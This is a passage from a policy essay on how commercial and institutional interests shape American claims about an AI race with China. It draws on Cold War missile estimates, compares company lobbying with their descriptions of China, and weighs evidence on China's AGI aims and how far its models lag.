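It also helps to find people who shared the agency's beliefs but not its interests. The State Department partly fits this description in 1960, and its high forecast suggests that much of the Air Force's alarm came from belief. Colonel McFarland was the opposite case. His career depended on the Air Force, but his job was to produce an agreed estimate, and he made the Air Force hand over its evidence.

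How an agency treats evidence can reveal more about its motives than its forecast does. Honest belief in Soviet aggression makes it hard to explain why an agency would withhold the data behind a list of launch sites, since someone who was sure of the sites would want others to see the data. The need for secrecy might explain it, but the other agencies had clearance for the same kinds of material.

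Finally, an estimate that serves an interest should change when the interest does. The Air Force first claimed that Moscow sought decisive superiority while it was fighting for its missile programme, and it won that programme. Yet Garthoff found the same dissent in most of the relevant estimates for the next thirty years. This persistence looks more like conviction or habit than a response to any one budget, but an air force always has another budget to defend, so interest may still have played a part.

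## What AI companies and governments say about China, and what they gain

American AI companies and officials often say that the United States is in a race with China. Most of them also want something that a race would help to justify, such as lighter regulation, a defence contract or tighter limits on chip exports. The Air Force likewise stood to gain from its claims about Soviet missiles in 1960, but those claims could later be checked by counting the missiles. Nobody can yet check most claims about what China would do with advanced AI, but we can predict what biased claims would look like and compare that with what people have written.

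### Five predictions

The experiments, historical cases and intelligence estimates support five predictions about how companies and governments will judge their rivals in AI.

1. What people say about a threat will follow their interest, up or down. The American military gave high counts of Soviet missiles when it wanted money to deter them, and low counts of enemy troops in Vietnam when it claimed to be winning. It would count against this prediction if speakers with opposite interests described China in the same way, or if a speaker's interest changed and the description did not.
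2. People will distort a rival's intentions more than capabilities that outsiders can measure. Satellite photographs ended the argument over how many missiles the Soviet Union had in 1961, but the Air Force went on dissenting about Soviet aims for decades. The prediction would be in trouble if companies with different interests agreed about what China wants but disagreed about how many chips it makes.
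3. People will examine unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence, as subjects did when a test found a supposedly harmful enzyme in their bodies. A speaker who rejected a helpful source for the same fault he found in an unhelpful one would be evidence against this.
4. People will underrate a threat if taking it seriously would cost them a lot or hurt their pride. Israel would have had to call up its reservists in 1973 if it had believed that Egypt would attack, and the trivia players made excuses for an opponent's perfect score. A company that warned early about a danger whose remedy would cost it money, or readily admitted that a rival had overtaken it, would count against this prediction.
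5. Distortion will shrink where somebody scores the judgements and the people making them know this beforehand. The prediction would fail if forecasters who lose points for their errors were as divided by their interests as lobbyists are.

The prediction about interests is easy to confirm unfairly, because one can usually find an interest that fits whatever somebody has said. To avoid this, we should work out a company's interest from what it sells and what it is asking for before reading its description of China. Lobbying documents are convenient because they usually contain both the request and the description. But we can't use them to test whether scoring forecasts would help, since nobody scores lobbyists' forecasts.

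### How the race became an argument

In April 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim published *When the Chips Are Down*, a historical study of how the American technology industry has used the idea of a race with China since 2017. The study connects the idea with the policies its promoters wanted, and finds that the industry has used it to argue for export controls, military partnerships and less regulation. Liu sets out much of the argument in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

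In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence and technology circles noticed immediately. In a sponsored article, the defence contractor and consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history".

In 2018, when Facebook was in trouble over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. Two years earlier, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government. His tone had changed along with his interests, but China had also published its AI plan in the meantime, which gave him some new evidence.

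Defence contractors that warn about China also stand to gain government contracts. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Transformer notes that Scale received a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, and that the software company Palantir, whose chief executive made similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The day after attending President Trump's second inauguration, Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "Must Win the AI War".

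This history is good evidence that people who warned about China often stood to gain, and that many asked for the benefit while giving the warning. It is weaker evidence that the gain produced the warning, because it covers only people who talked about China. A better test would also examine how people with nothing to gain talk, and how many companies had as much to gain but didn't mention China. Researchers could use the more than 10,000 public comments on the planned US AI strategy that the White House (2025) published in April 2025, which came from companies, universities, local governments and others. One group could record what each commenter stood to gain, while another rated how threatening each comment made China sound without knowing who had written it.

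The critics have ties to AI companies too. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has close links with Anthropic. The article discloses this and still criticises both Anthropic and research groups that Open Philanthropy funded, so the connection doesn't seem to have softened its criticism much.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined a series of six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Leach classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of testimony, mostly about three lines long, into themes. Ten of the sixteen participants in this analysis represented industry, although Leach elsewhere gives the number of witnesses as 21.

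Industry witnesses and senators often said that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were building something that promoted American values. Leach calls the last idea "AI nationalism" and argues that senators took it up after industry representatives had laid it out.

Leach's examples do not support that order of events well. Senator Chris Coons worried at the first hearing that China would build AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, spoke of preserving America's lead at the third hearing, and at the fifth Rijul Gupta, the head of a small AI company, warned against copying Chinese regulation. Coons may have heard the idea from lobbyists earlier or reached it without them. Leach's theme is also broad enough to include a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that new laws should not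 stop small companies from innovating, which has nothing to do with China. So the study is better evidence that industry dominated the witness list than that industry inflated a threat.

Researchers disagree about where the main pressure came from. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that since the mid-2010s people and groups motivated by industry interests have used the idea of an arms race mainly to resist regulation. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025), a review of the academic and policy literature, gives more weight to governments and policy experts, who treat AI as a security matter because it has military as well as civilian uses. The two accounts are compatible, since companies can more easily persuade officials who already fear China.

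### Companies that want different things

If interests shape what companies say, companies that want different policies should describe China differently.

OpenAI (2025) sent the White House its proposals for a national AI Action Plan on 13 March 2025. Christopher Lehane, its vice president for global affairs, described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and listed four Chinese advantages. He said that China, as an authoritarian state, could quickly gather data, energy, talent and money, and that it could use its Belt and Road Initiative to coerce other countries into adopting Chinese AI. He said China also benefited from American states' AI laws, which were easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, and from limits on training AI with copyrighted material, which would hold back companies that obeyed them while Chinese companies ignored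 them.

In its submission, OpenAI complained about the 781 AI bills in the states that year and asked for protection from state rules on the safety of the most advanced models, in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. It also wanted copyright policy to let it keep training on copyrighted material. According to Transformer, the submission mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal.

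A rule that binds only one competitor does help its rival, whatever the rival intends. But how much it helps depends on how burdensome the rule is, and a description of the Communist Party's ambitions is no evidence about that.

OpenAI was also more careful about what China could do than about what it wanted. It judged R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January, to be "at best on par with several US models". But it made its claim about China's determination without hedging, in the same sentence as a prediction that American companies were approaching AGI. The State Council's 2017 plan had set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, which is a different aim from beating America to AGI. One would expect this difference in care if people distort rivals' intentions more than their measurable capabilities.

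In a second letter to the same office that October, OpenAI (2025) welcomed the finished Action Plan and asked the government to close an "electron gap" with China, meaning a gap in new generating capacity. Unlike the missile gap, this one is easy to check, because power stations are hard to hide. But the choice of gap still followed the company's needs, since it needed power for enormous data centres at the time.

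Meta has relied more on advertising. In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race with China. According to Transformer, the group's chief executive has argued that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had paid for a website making a similar argument against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models.

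Technology companies used the argument against other laws before they used it against AI laws. In 2021, when Congress was considering antitrust bills to break up or restrain the largest of them, twelve former national security officials warned in a letter that the bills would help foreign rivals. Politico reported that all twelve had ties to organisations that were linked to the big technology companies or took money from them. Lobbyists predicted a loss to China from privacy rules, then from antitrust bills, then from AI safety laws. They could have been right each time, but whether they give the warning seems to depend more on who dislikes a law than on what the law does.

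In its policy paper *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, Anthropic asked the American government to tighten controls on chips for China and to stop Chinese companies from "distilling" American models, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic thought these measures might secure the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

Six days later, in *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests*, Tang and Hu (2026) accused the company of protecting its profits. They have a point, since Anthropic's Chinese competitors would compete less well with fewer chips. Their article appeared in Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper with its own interest in discrediting the controls.

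Anthropic's argument for export controls depends on China being dangerous but short of chips, because the controls would be pointless if China could make enough for itself. As evidence of the danger, the company points to the Communist Party's use of AI for censorship, hacking and the surveillance of Xinjiang. As evidence of the shortage, it cites an analysis which found that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones because they have talented staff, exploit loopholes in the controls and distil American models.

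A writer at Lawfare interprets the same three years in the opposite way. America kept tightening the controls, yet the gap narrowed, and Chinese models came to handle about 61 per cent of the usage among top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different companies' models. Anthropic can answer that the gap narrowed because of evasion, but if it had widened, Anthropic could have said that the controls were working. Dulles interpreted Soviet arms cuts with similar flexibility, though the comparison is limited because investigators can estimate how many chips smugglers moved and how much distillation improved a model, and so find out whether evasion is enough to explain the narrowing.

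In the paper, Anthropic may also have judged unwelcome evidence more harshly. It quotes executives at Chinese AI companies who say that a shortage of American chips is holding them back, but dismisses Chinese officials and state media who call the controls futile as "likely angling to influence US policymakers". It is reasonable to put more trust in people who admit a weakness, but one of those executives was also rejecting the worry that imported chips would slow China's efforts to make its own, an argument that might persuade Beijing to let his company buy them. Anthropic considered only the motives of the officials and state media, perhaps because it wanted the controls, or because it already had good reason to think they worked.

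Nvidia designs most of the chips in question and wants to sell them. Its chief scientist, Dally, told the senators in 2023 that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", as Leach records. In January 2025, when the Biden administration proposed limits on chip sales to most of the world, Nvidia called them "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". That July, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNN that Americans need not worry about the Chinese military using Nvidia's chips, since the military could not rely on a supply that Washington might cut off. But in November he told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race, then issued a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind" America. At CSIS in December, he said that American chips were generations ahead, but that anybody who thought China couldn't manufacture was "missing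 a big idea".

The table compares what the companies asked for with how they described China.

| Speaker | What it wanted | How it described China |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | fewer state laws, freedom to train on copyrighted work | determined to overtake America and close behind |
| American Edge Project, funded by Meta | fewer state laws | ready to surge ahead if America slows down |
| Anthropic | tighter chip controls | dangerous if it leads, but short of chips |
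| Nvidia | freedom to sell chips abroad | able to make its own chips, and no great danger if it buys Nvidia's |

All these descriptions suit the speakers, but "more alarmed" or "less alarmed" is too crude a measure of the effect, because an interest affects which part of a threat a speaker emphasises. Nvidia wants to trade with China, and Huang rates China's abilities highly because that makes controls look useless. A simple version of the prediction would have had him call China weak and harmless. McNamara did something similar to Huang when he argued that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any American missile defence.

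This also makes the prediction easier to satisfy, which is a reason to look for cases that don't fit. Commercial interest alone doesn't explain the differences between OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell similar products and answered the same White House request in March 2025. In *OpenAI #11*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considered Anthropic's answer modest and full of thoughtful details, and accused OpenAI of "full jingoism" from its first paragraph. The two companies also drew different lessons from a close contest. OpenAI wanted protection from state safety laws, while Anthropic's 2026 paper warned that a close race would pressure companies to skip safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate.

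It also helps to compare a company with people who share its view but not its business. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional committee that investigates competition with China's Communist Party, agrees with Anthropic that China has excellent engineers but can't make advanced chips at the scale it needs, and that America should close the gaps in its controls. The committee's members don't sell AI models, but they have voters to answer to and their committee's importance depends on competition with China, so they aren't disinterested either.

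### Official warnings and the people who wrote them

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its members included senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google's cloud business. In its final report in 2021, the commission said China's "plans, resources and progress" should concern all Americans. According to Transformer, its recommendations included more federal money for AI research, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers, and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment.

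Several commissioners' employers could expect to win some of that spending. Leach cites Meredith Whittaker's criticism that the commission wanted public money for a national AI research infrastructure and presented it as "democratizing" access, when the spending also suited the industry. But a commission that excluded everyone who worked for AI companies would have lacked much of the relevant expertise. The CIA faced the same problem in 1959, when it asked people from weapons firms to assess Soviet missiles. That panel lowered the estimates, so we can't infer from the commission's membership that it was wrong.

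The chip controls of October 2022 are harder to explain by commercial interest, since they cost American chip companies sales. According to Transformer, WIRED traced much of the work to a few officials who had overlapped at the White House science office and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied threats to human survival at Oxford and worked for Schmidt's commission. Some officials came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. An official who believed all three would want to slow China down even if he had no commercial motive and no clear evidence that China was trying to build AGI.

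In November 2024, another congressional body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. One of its commissioners, Jacob Helberg, was an adviser to Palantir's chief executive and later became an under secretary of state. A programme of that size would create a lot of work for companies like Palantir. But as with Schmidt's commission, one member's job doesn't explain why the whole commission made its recommendation.

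The name was an awkward choice for anyone worried about misjudging rivals. The United States began the original Manhattan Project largely because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. That fear was reasonable at the time, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only a few years earlier. By late 1944, American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was not close to building a bomb, but the work continued. A project on that scale soon comes to serve other purposes, and the people running it may not stop when the rival drops out.

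Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It proposes removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws, building data centres faster and buying more AI for the government, all of which the industry welcomed. Several of the officials responsible came from that industry. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was a technology investor, Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI.

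They had also changed what the race was about. Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks said that America would win if the world ran on American technology instead of China's. By that definition, selling chips abroad is a way of winning. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, an advanced chip, to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25 per cent of the revenue. An essay published that October, Phenomenal World (2025), had already linked the loosening of controls to companies that needed markets outside the United States. The government's share of the revenue gave it another reason to think such sales were safe.

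*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* takes the H200 decision as a sign that the American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Both administrations cited competition with China, Biden's when it restricted chip sales and Trump's when it allowed some, so the claim that there is a race did not determine the policy. Either administration's choice might reflect the companies it listened to, or its honest view of how soon AGI would come. An official has good reason to withhold chips if he expects AGI in three years, but to sell them if he expects an ordinary contest for customers.

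Politicians of both parties use the same language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation (2025)* quotes a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Altman, a witness there, asked for regulation "that does not slow us down". The parties' agreement is weaker evidence of a real threat than it may seem, because both are on the same side in a dispute between Washington and Beijing, and neither gains much by telling voters that China is less dangerous than they think.

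### People can profit from true beliefs

The warnings about China may be true even if the people giving them benefit. In 1960, the US Army had an interest in low estimates of Soviet missiles, and its estimates came closest to the truth. Judging whether China is racing to build AGI requires evidence from China. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin severely criticises American strategy but accepts that "the competition with China is real and the risks are genuine".

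Some people also held these beliefs before they could make money from them. In a 2014 book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed how the first project to build a superintelligent AI might gain a "decisive strategic advantage". The companies now making the argument didn't have products to sell until years later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay in 2024 warning that "the free world's very survival is at stake". Shortly afterwards he started an investment fund, which Transformer says now manages over $1.5 billion. He may have had the fund in mind when he wrote the essay, but the simpler explanation is that he invested according to what he already believed.

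Other companies have given up revenue. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling its services to companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A company only pretending to worry about China would have had less reason to do this, though the policy also kept Anthropic's models away from competitors who might copy them and may have helped its reputation in Washington.

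People who held a belief before they stood to gain from it didn't invent it for profit. But interests can still influence public debate, because companies and agencies can choose whom to hire, fund and quote. If ten researchers honestly hold different views of China and a defence contractor promotes the most alarmed one, the public hears an exaggerated threat even though nobody has lied or deceived themselves. A chip company could likewise make the threat seem smaller than it is by promoting the least alarmed researcher. This may be the most common way interests affect the AI debate, and studying whether individuals are sincere wouldn't reveal it.

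Early belief in one claim also doesn't show that someone believed another early. Bostrom's argument was about what would happen if somebody built superintelligence first. It gives no reason to think that the Chinese government is trying to build it first, or that it would continue if America stopped.

### What people privately believed

The most direct accusation of insincerity is against Altman. According to Transformer, The New Yorker reported that in 2017 he told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

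If Altman had no evidence for such a project and knew it, this was strategic exaggeration. But the official was inferring a motive. China published its AI plan that same year, and someone already worried about AGI could have misread an ambitious industrial policy as a secret crash programme. Altman might also have believed a rumour too readily because it helped his case, which would be motivated reasoning. The claim supported different requests over the years, from public money in 2017 to protection from state laws in OpenAI's 2025 submission, but that could have happened whether the worry was sincere or a sales pitch.

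Lobbying documents are especially poor evidence of what people sincerely believe, because lobbyists write them to persuade a particular reader and everyone involved knows which arguments work. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret that people in Washington can get almost any proposal through by linking it to China. A company that feared China and one that didn't would therefore write similar letters. The foreign policy professionals Cerny and Truex interviewed similarly emphasised threats so that people would listen.

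Comparing public statements with private ones helps a little. Axios reported in January 2025 that Biden's senior officials kept returning to China in background conversations and described every move as meant to stop it from winning, which matches what they said publicly. But officials speaking on background expect their words to be printed. In his farewell address, five days before he left office, Biden insisted that America, "not China", must lead in AI. He had no election left to win, but he still had a record to defend, including the chip controls.

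Actions are hard to interpret too. Someone who calls China a rival for global dominance could sincerely believe it and still support selling it advanced chips, even though the sales seem to contradict the claim. Sacks, the presidential adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Aschenbrenner's fund invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, which suggests that he expects an AI boom. But those investments would pay off even if American companies raced only against each other, so they are weak evidence of what he thinks of China.

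Documents a company writes for people who can't grant it favours would reveal more about what it believes about China. To plan its own spending, a company needs to estimate when Chinese competitors will catch up, and overestimating them could lead it to waste money. If its internal forecasts were much less alarming than its letters to the White House, that would be evidence of exaggeration. If they matched, the company might still have fooled itself, and checking that would require comparing the forecasts with what Chinese companies went on to do.

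## Evidence on China's AI aims and capabilities

OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. Checking a claim like that requires separate evidence about aims and capabilities, because a country can have excellent models without seeking AGI, or want AGI badly but lack the chips to build it. China's plans, budgets and purchases provide some evidence of what its government is trying to do, and tests of Chinese models show what its companies can build.

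### General AI in China's plans

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017 (translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). The OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan* lists the main targets. China's AI industry was to match its competitors by 2020 and lead the world in some fields by 2025. By 2030, China was to be the primary centre of AI innovation, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan. China could meet all of these targets without building AGI.

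Whether the plan mentions AGI depends on the translation. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* explains that the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The first translation suggests a machine that matches people at most mental work, but the last could describe a chatbot that translates letters and writes computer code. Johnson (2025), in Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, cites the 2017 wording as a sign that the Party has always counted AGI as part of frontier AI. Someone who already expects China to race will find the first translation natural, and may then quote it as further evidence of a race.

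In August 2025, the State Council issued its "AI+" Initiative, which aims to put AI to use in 90 per cent of the economy by 2030. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) nonetheless called it Beijing's latest strategy for winning the AI race. In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, the Chinese scholar Gong Ke pointed out that the document contains nothing about AGI or chips. He added that the government understands the importance of both but puts more emphasis on getting AI into production and daily life.

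The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, mentions general AI in half a sentence. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) reports that under the draft plan, China will "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". EUCLERA's English translation of the final plan, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, uses the phrase "actively exploring pathways towards general AI".

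The online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* quotes the Chinese sentence, which has no word for "actively". One participant observed that the term translated as "AGI" had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and argued for translating it as "general-purpose" AI. Another reply was that a five-year plan matters more than the 2017 document, because officials' promotions usually depend on the plan's priorities.

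So general AI has probably risen on Beijing's agenda, but from a low base. The plan's word "exploring" doesn't commit the government to a date or a budget. The plan devotes most of a chapter to the AI+ Initiative, with separate passages on factories, schools, health care and care for the elderly. The government promises "feasibility studies" for ultra-large clusters of AI chips, while American companies are already building clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips.

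A government would not publish a secret crash programme in its five-year plan, but it would struggle to hide one completely, just as the Soviet Union would have struggled to hide the workers needed to build 500 missile sites. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and colleagues report that they do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls that characterised the nuclear arms race.

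### How specialists read the evidence

Most specialists on Chinese AI policy doubt that the government is racing to AGI. Sheehan's *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* treats AI+ as a plan to spread AI through the economy. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, argues in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in machines such as cars and robots. In *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), published in his newsletter High Capacity, he distinguishes the country's technology leaders, who talk openly about AGI, from its policymakers, who do not seem focused on racing to it.

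In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) gave similar evidence to the congressional commission that had proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. He said American companies were racing to build the most capable systems whatever the cost, while China was trying to "maximize reach" with free models that are good enough for many uses. He warned the commissioners against "mirroring", the assumption that China shares America's fixation on the most advanced models. American analysts made this mistake in 1960, when they assumed that Soviet planners cared most about missiles that could reach America.

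ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. ChinaTalk thought the sceptic had the better case, especially on government policy, according to the verdict quoted in *Comprehensive up-to-date resources*. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expect AGI soon, no central project to build it, and an enormous funding gap between Chinese and American laboratories. It also objected that the question treats "China" as a single actor, when ministries, local governments and company founders want different things. Jervis noticed the same mistake in leaders who thought their rivals were more united than they were.

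The specialists have mostly read the same public documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate sources. Diffusion is also weak evidence against a race, because a government would probably encourage companies to use AI, which brings in revenue and data, whether or not it wanted AGI.

Beijing's decisions about chips are more informative, because they limited China's own computing power. Chan reports that after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chips to China, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry. According to Lohn, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the Senate in April 2026 that China had not yet bought any. A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and thought the winner would dominate the world, would have wanted those chips at once, whereas one that expected a decades-long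 contest might accept a shortage now to avoid depending on a rival later. The import limits are therefore good evidence against a crash programme, but they don't show that China's long-term aims are harmless.

Chan also thinks China chose its approach partly because its companies lack the chips and money to compete on computing power. If so, China may be more interested in AGI than its approach suggests. But a writer in American Affairs warns against assuming that diffusion is China's second choice, since Beijing may sincerely think it matters more.

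Beijing's preference for diffusion predates the chip shortage, though the shortage may have strengthened it. America imposed its main chip controls in October 2022, but Beijing had been promoting the use of digital technology across the economy since at least its "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, trace that strategy as a forerunner of China's AI policy. They also found that Chinese developers' activity on open AI software rose more than Americans' did around the times when America tightened its policy. This is a correlation, and other changes in Chinese AI at the same time could have contributed to it.

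### The case that China is racing, or soon will be

Some Chinese executives talk about AGI much as their American counterparts do. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI "a certainty" and said that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to Chan, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is another exception to the general lack of interest in AGI. Such statements help a company attract investors and engineers, which is a reason to discount them, but anyone who takes Sam Altman's ambitions seriously should take Wu's seriously too.

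Johnson argues that Beijing is combining diffusion and AGI in a single state-directed project, and that it expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to deploy breakthroughs on a large scale. CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* describes local AGI projects in the city and argues that exposing AI to real-world problems supports China's "march to general AI". The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) takes the opposite view, but The Wire China has also published an article that calls it a misconception that Beijing's focus on deployment means China is not "AGI-pilled", or convinced of AGI's importance.

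The argument that diffusion and AGI go together could well be right, but it risks becoming impossible to disprove. If plans about AGI and plans to put AI in hospitals both count as evidence that China wants AGI, then no Chinese AI policy could count against the claim. Dulles reasoned this way about Soviet arms cuts. Anyone making the argument should be able to say what China would do differently if it did not want AGI.

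Heavy spending would be one such sign. The Chinese state supports AI through local governments, computing subsidies and laboratories such as the Shanghai AI Lab. But by March 2026, according to Chan, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion of AI spending for that year, and nobody has found a Chinese programme of that size.

Lohn told the commission that Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. This shows that they badly want computing power, but they would want it for serving paying customers as well as for building AGI. Lohn notes that the smugglers were evading both Chinese and American restrictions, which makes their actions poor evidence of what Beijing wants.

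China's practice of releasing AI models openly may be starting to change. In July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the heads of Chinese laboratories said that the government had not pressed them to stop. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* contrasts this with public reports that Beijing was considering limits on exporting advanced models. A state that expected AI models to decide the balance of power would be foolish to give away its best ones, so a ban on open release would be evidence that China is racing. It would not be conclusive, because Beijing could also be protecting its companies' profits or worrying about misuse.

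Finally, China's plans can change. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that China's leaders promise "extraordinary measures" in the new five-year plan to help the country lead in AI, quantum computing and other technologies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that the situation could be very different "if and when" the Party mobilises. Chinese AI enthusiasts already follow Silicon Valley closely. ChinaTalk's *Inside China’s Giant AGI Wiki* reports that the highest-ranked person based in China was ninth in a ranking of the world's AI leaders on a large Chinese website about AGI. If Chinese officials come to share Silicon Valley's beliefs, they could adopt its urgency too. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could itself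 lead China to start racing.

The evidence that China might start racing is much stronger than the evidence that it is racing now. That possibility is a good reason to watch Chinese data centres and chip purchases, because missing a change would do much more harm than watching unnecessarily. It is a weaker reason to skip safety tests, because skipping them would be harmful if China did not start racing.

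### How far behind Chinese models are

Outsiders can test Chinese models directly, and their estimates of the gap are fairly similar. In May 2026, Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reported a Commerce Department finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind the American frontier. Two weeks earlier, Lohn said Chinese models tended to be about half a year behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates a four-month gap between open and closed models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

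| Source | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | one leading Chinese model against the American frontier | about 8 months |
| Lohn | Chinese models in general against American leaders | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI | open models against closed ones | about 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | cyber tasks only | 4–7 months |

These figures don't contradict one another, because they measure different things. Epoch's is the gap between open models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. It is a rough guide to the gap between China and America, since most of China's leading models are open and most of America's are closed. But it would shrink if an American company released a better open model, even if China had made no progress.

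A gap in months also doesn't show how much worse the trailing model is. Suppose the best American model solves 40 per cent of the problems in a test in January and 80 per cent in September, when the best Chinese model reaches 40 per cent. The Chinese model is eight months behind and solves half as many problems. If the American model had improved only to 44 per cent by September, the gap would still be eight months, but hardly anyone would notice the difference in ability. When progress speeds up, that difference grows even if the lag in months stays the same.

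Public tests may understate the American lead, because companies don't release everything they build. When Lohn testified, Anthropic had not released its Mythos model to the public, and he said that China would have to steal the model to find out what it could do. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but they often give models away, which suggests they hold back less.

It is also unclear how much of China's progress depends on America's. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) reports similar accusations against Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, and says China's leaders have not pressed companies to stop. Chan thinks distillation explains only part of their success, because Chinese laboratories have also published real innovations that American AI leaders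 recognise. The extent of this dependence matters for judging a race, because a developer that learns mostly from a rival's models can stay a few months behind indefinitely but will struggle to overtake the rival, and would slow down if the rival did.

### The DeepSeek surprise

Some Americans had recently thought the gap was much wider. In May 2024, Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive whose commission had warned about China three years earlier, said America was probably two or three years ahead of China. That December, he said China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months.

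DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its stock market value in a day, and President Trump called the model a "wake-up call" for American industry. But much of the news about DeepSeek had been public for a month. In December, the company had said in a technical report that the final training run for V3, the model underlying R1, cost less than $6 million, excluding research and earlier experiments.

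American executives may have underestimated China simply because they, like most people, expected the chip controls to work and paid little attention to Chinese laboratories. That would be an unmotivated bias. The executives also had reasons of pride and money to believe that only American companies could build such models, but those motives don't easily explain why others made the same mistake. Schmidt had spent years warning about China and still overestimated the American lead. Investors, who lose money by misjudging companies, were surprised as well.

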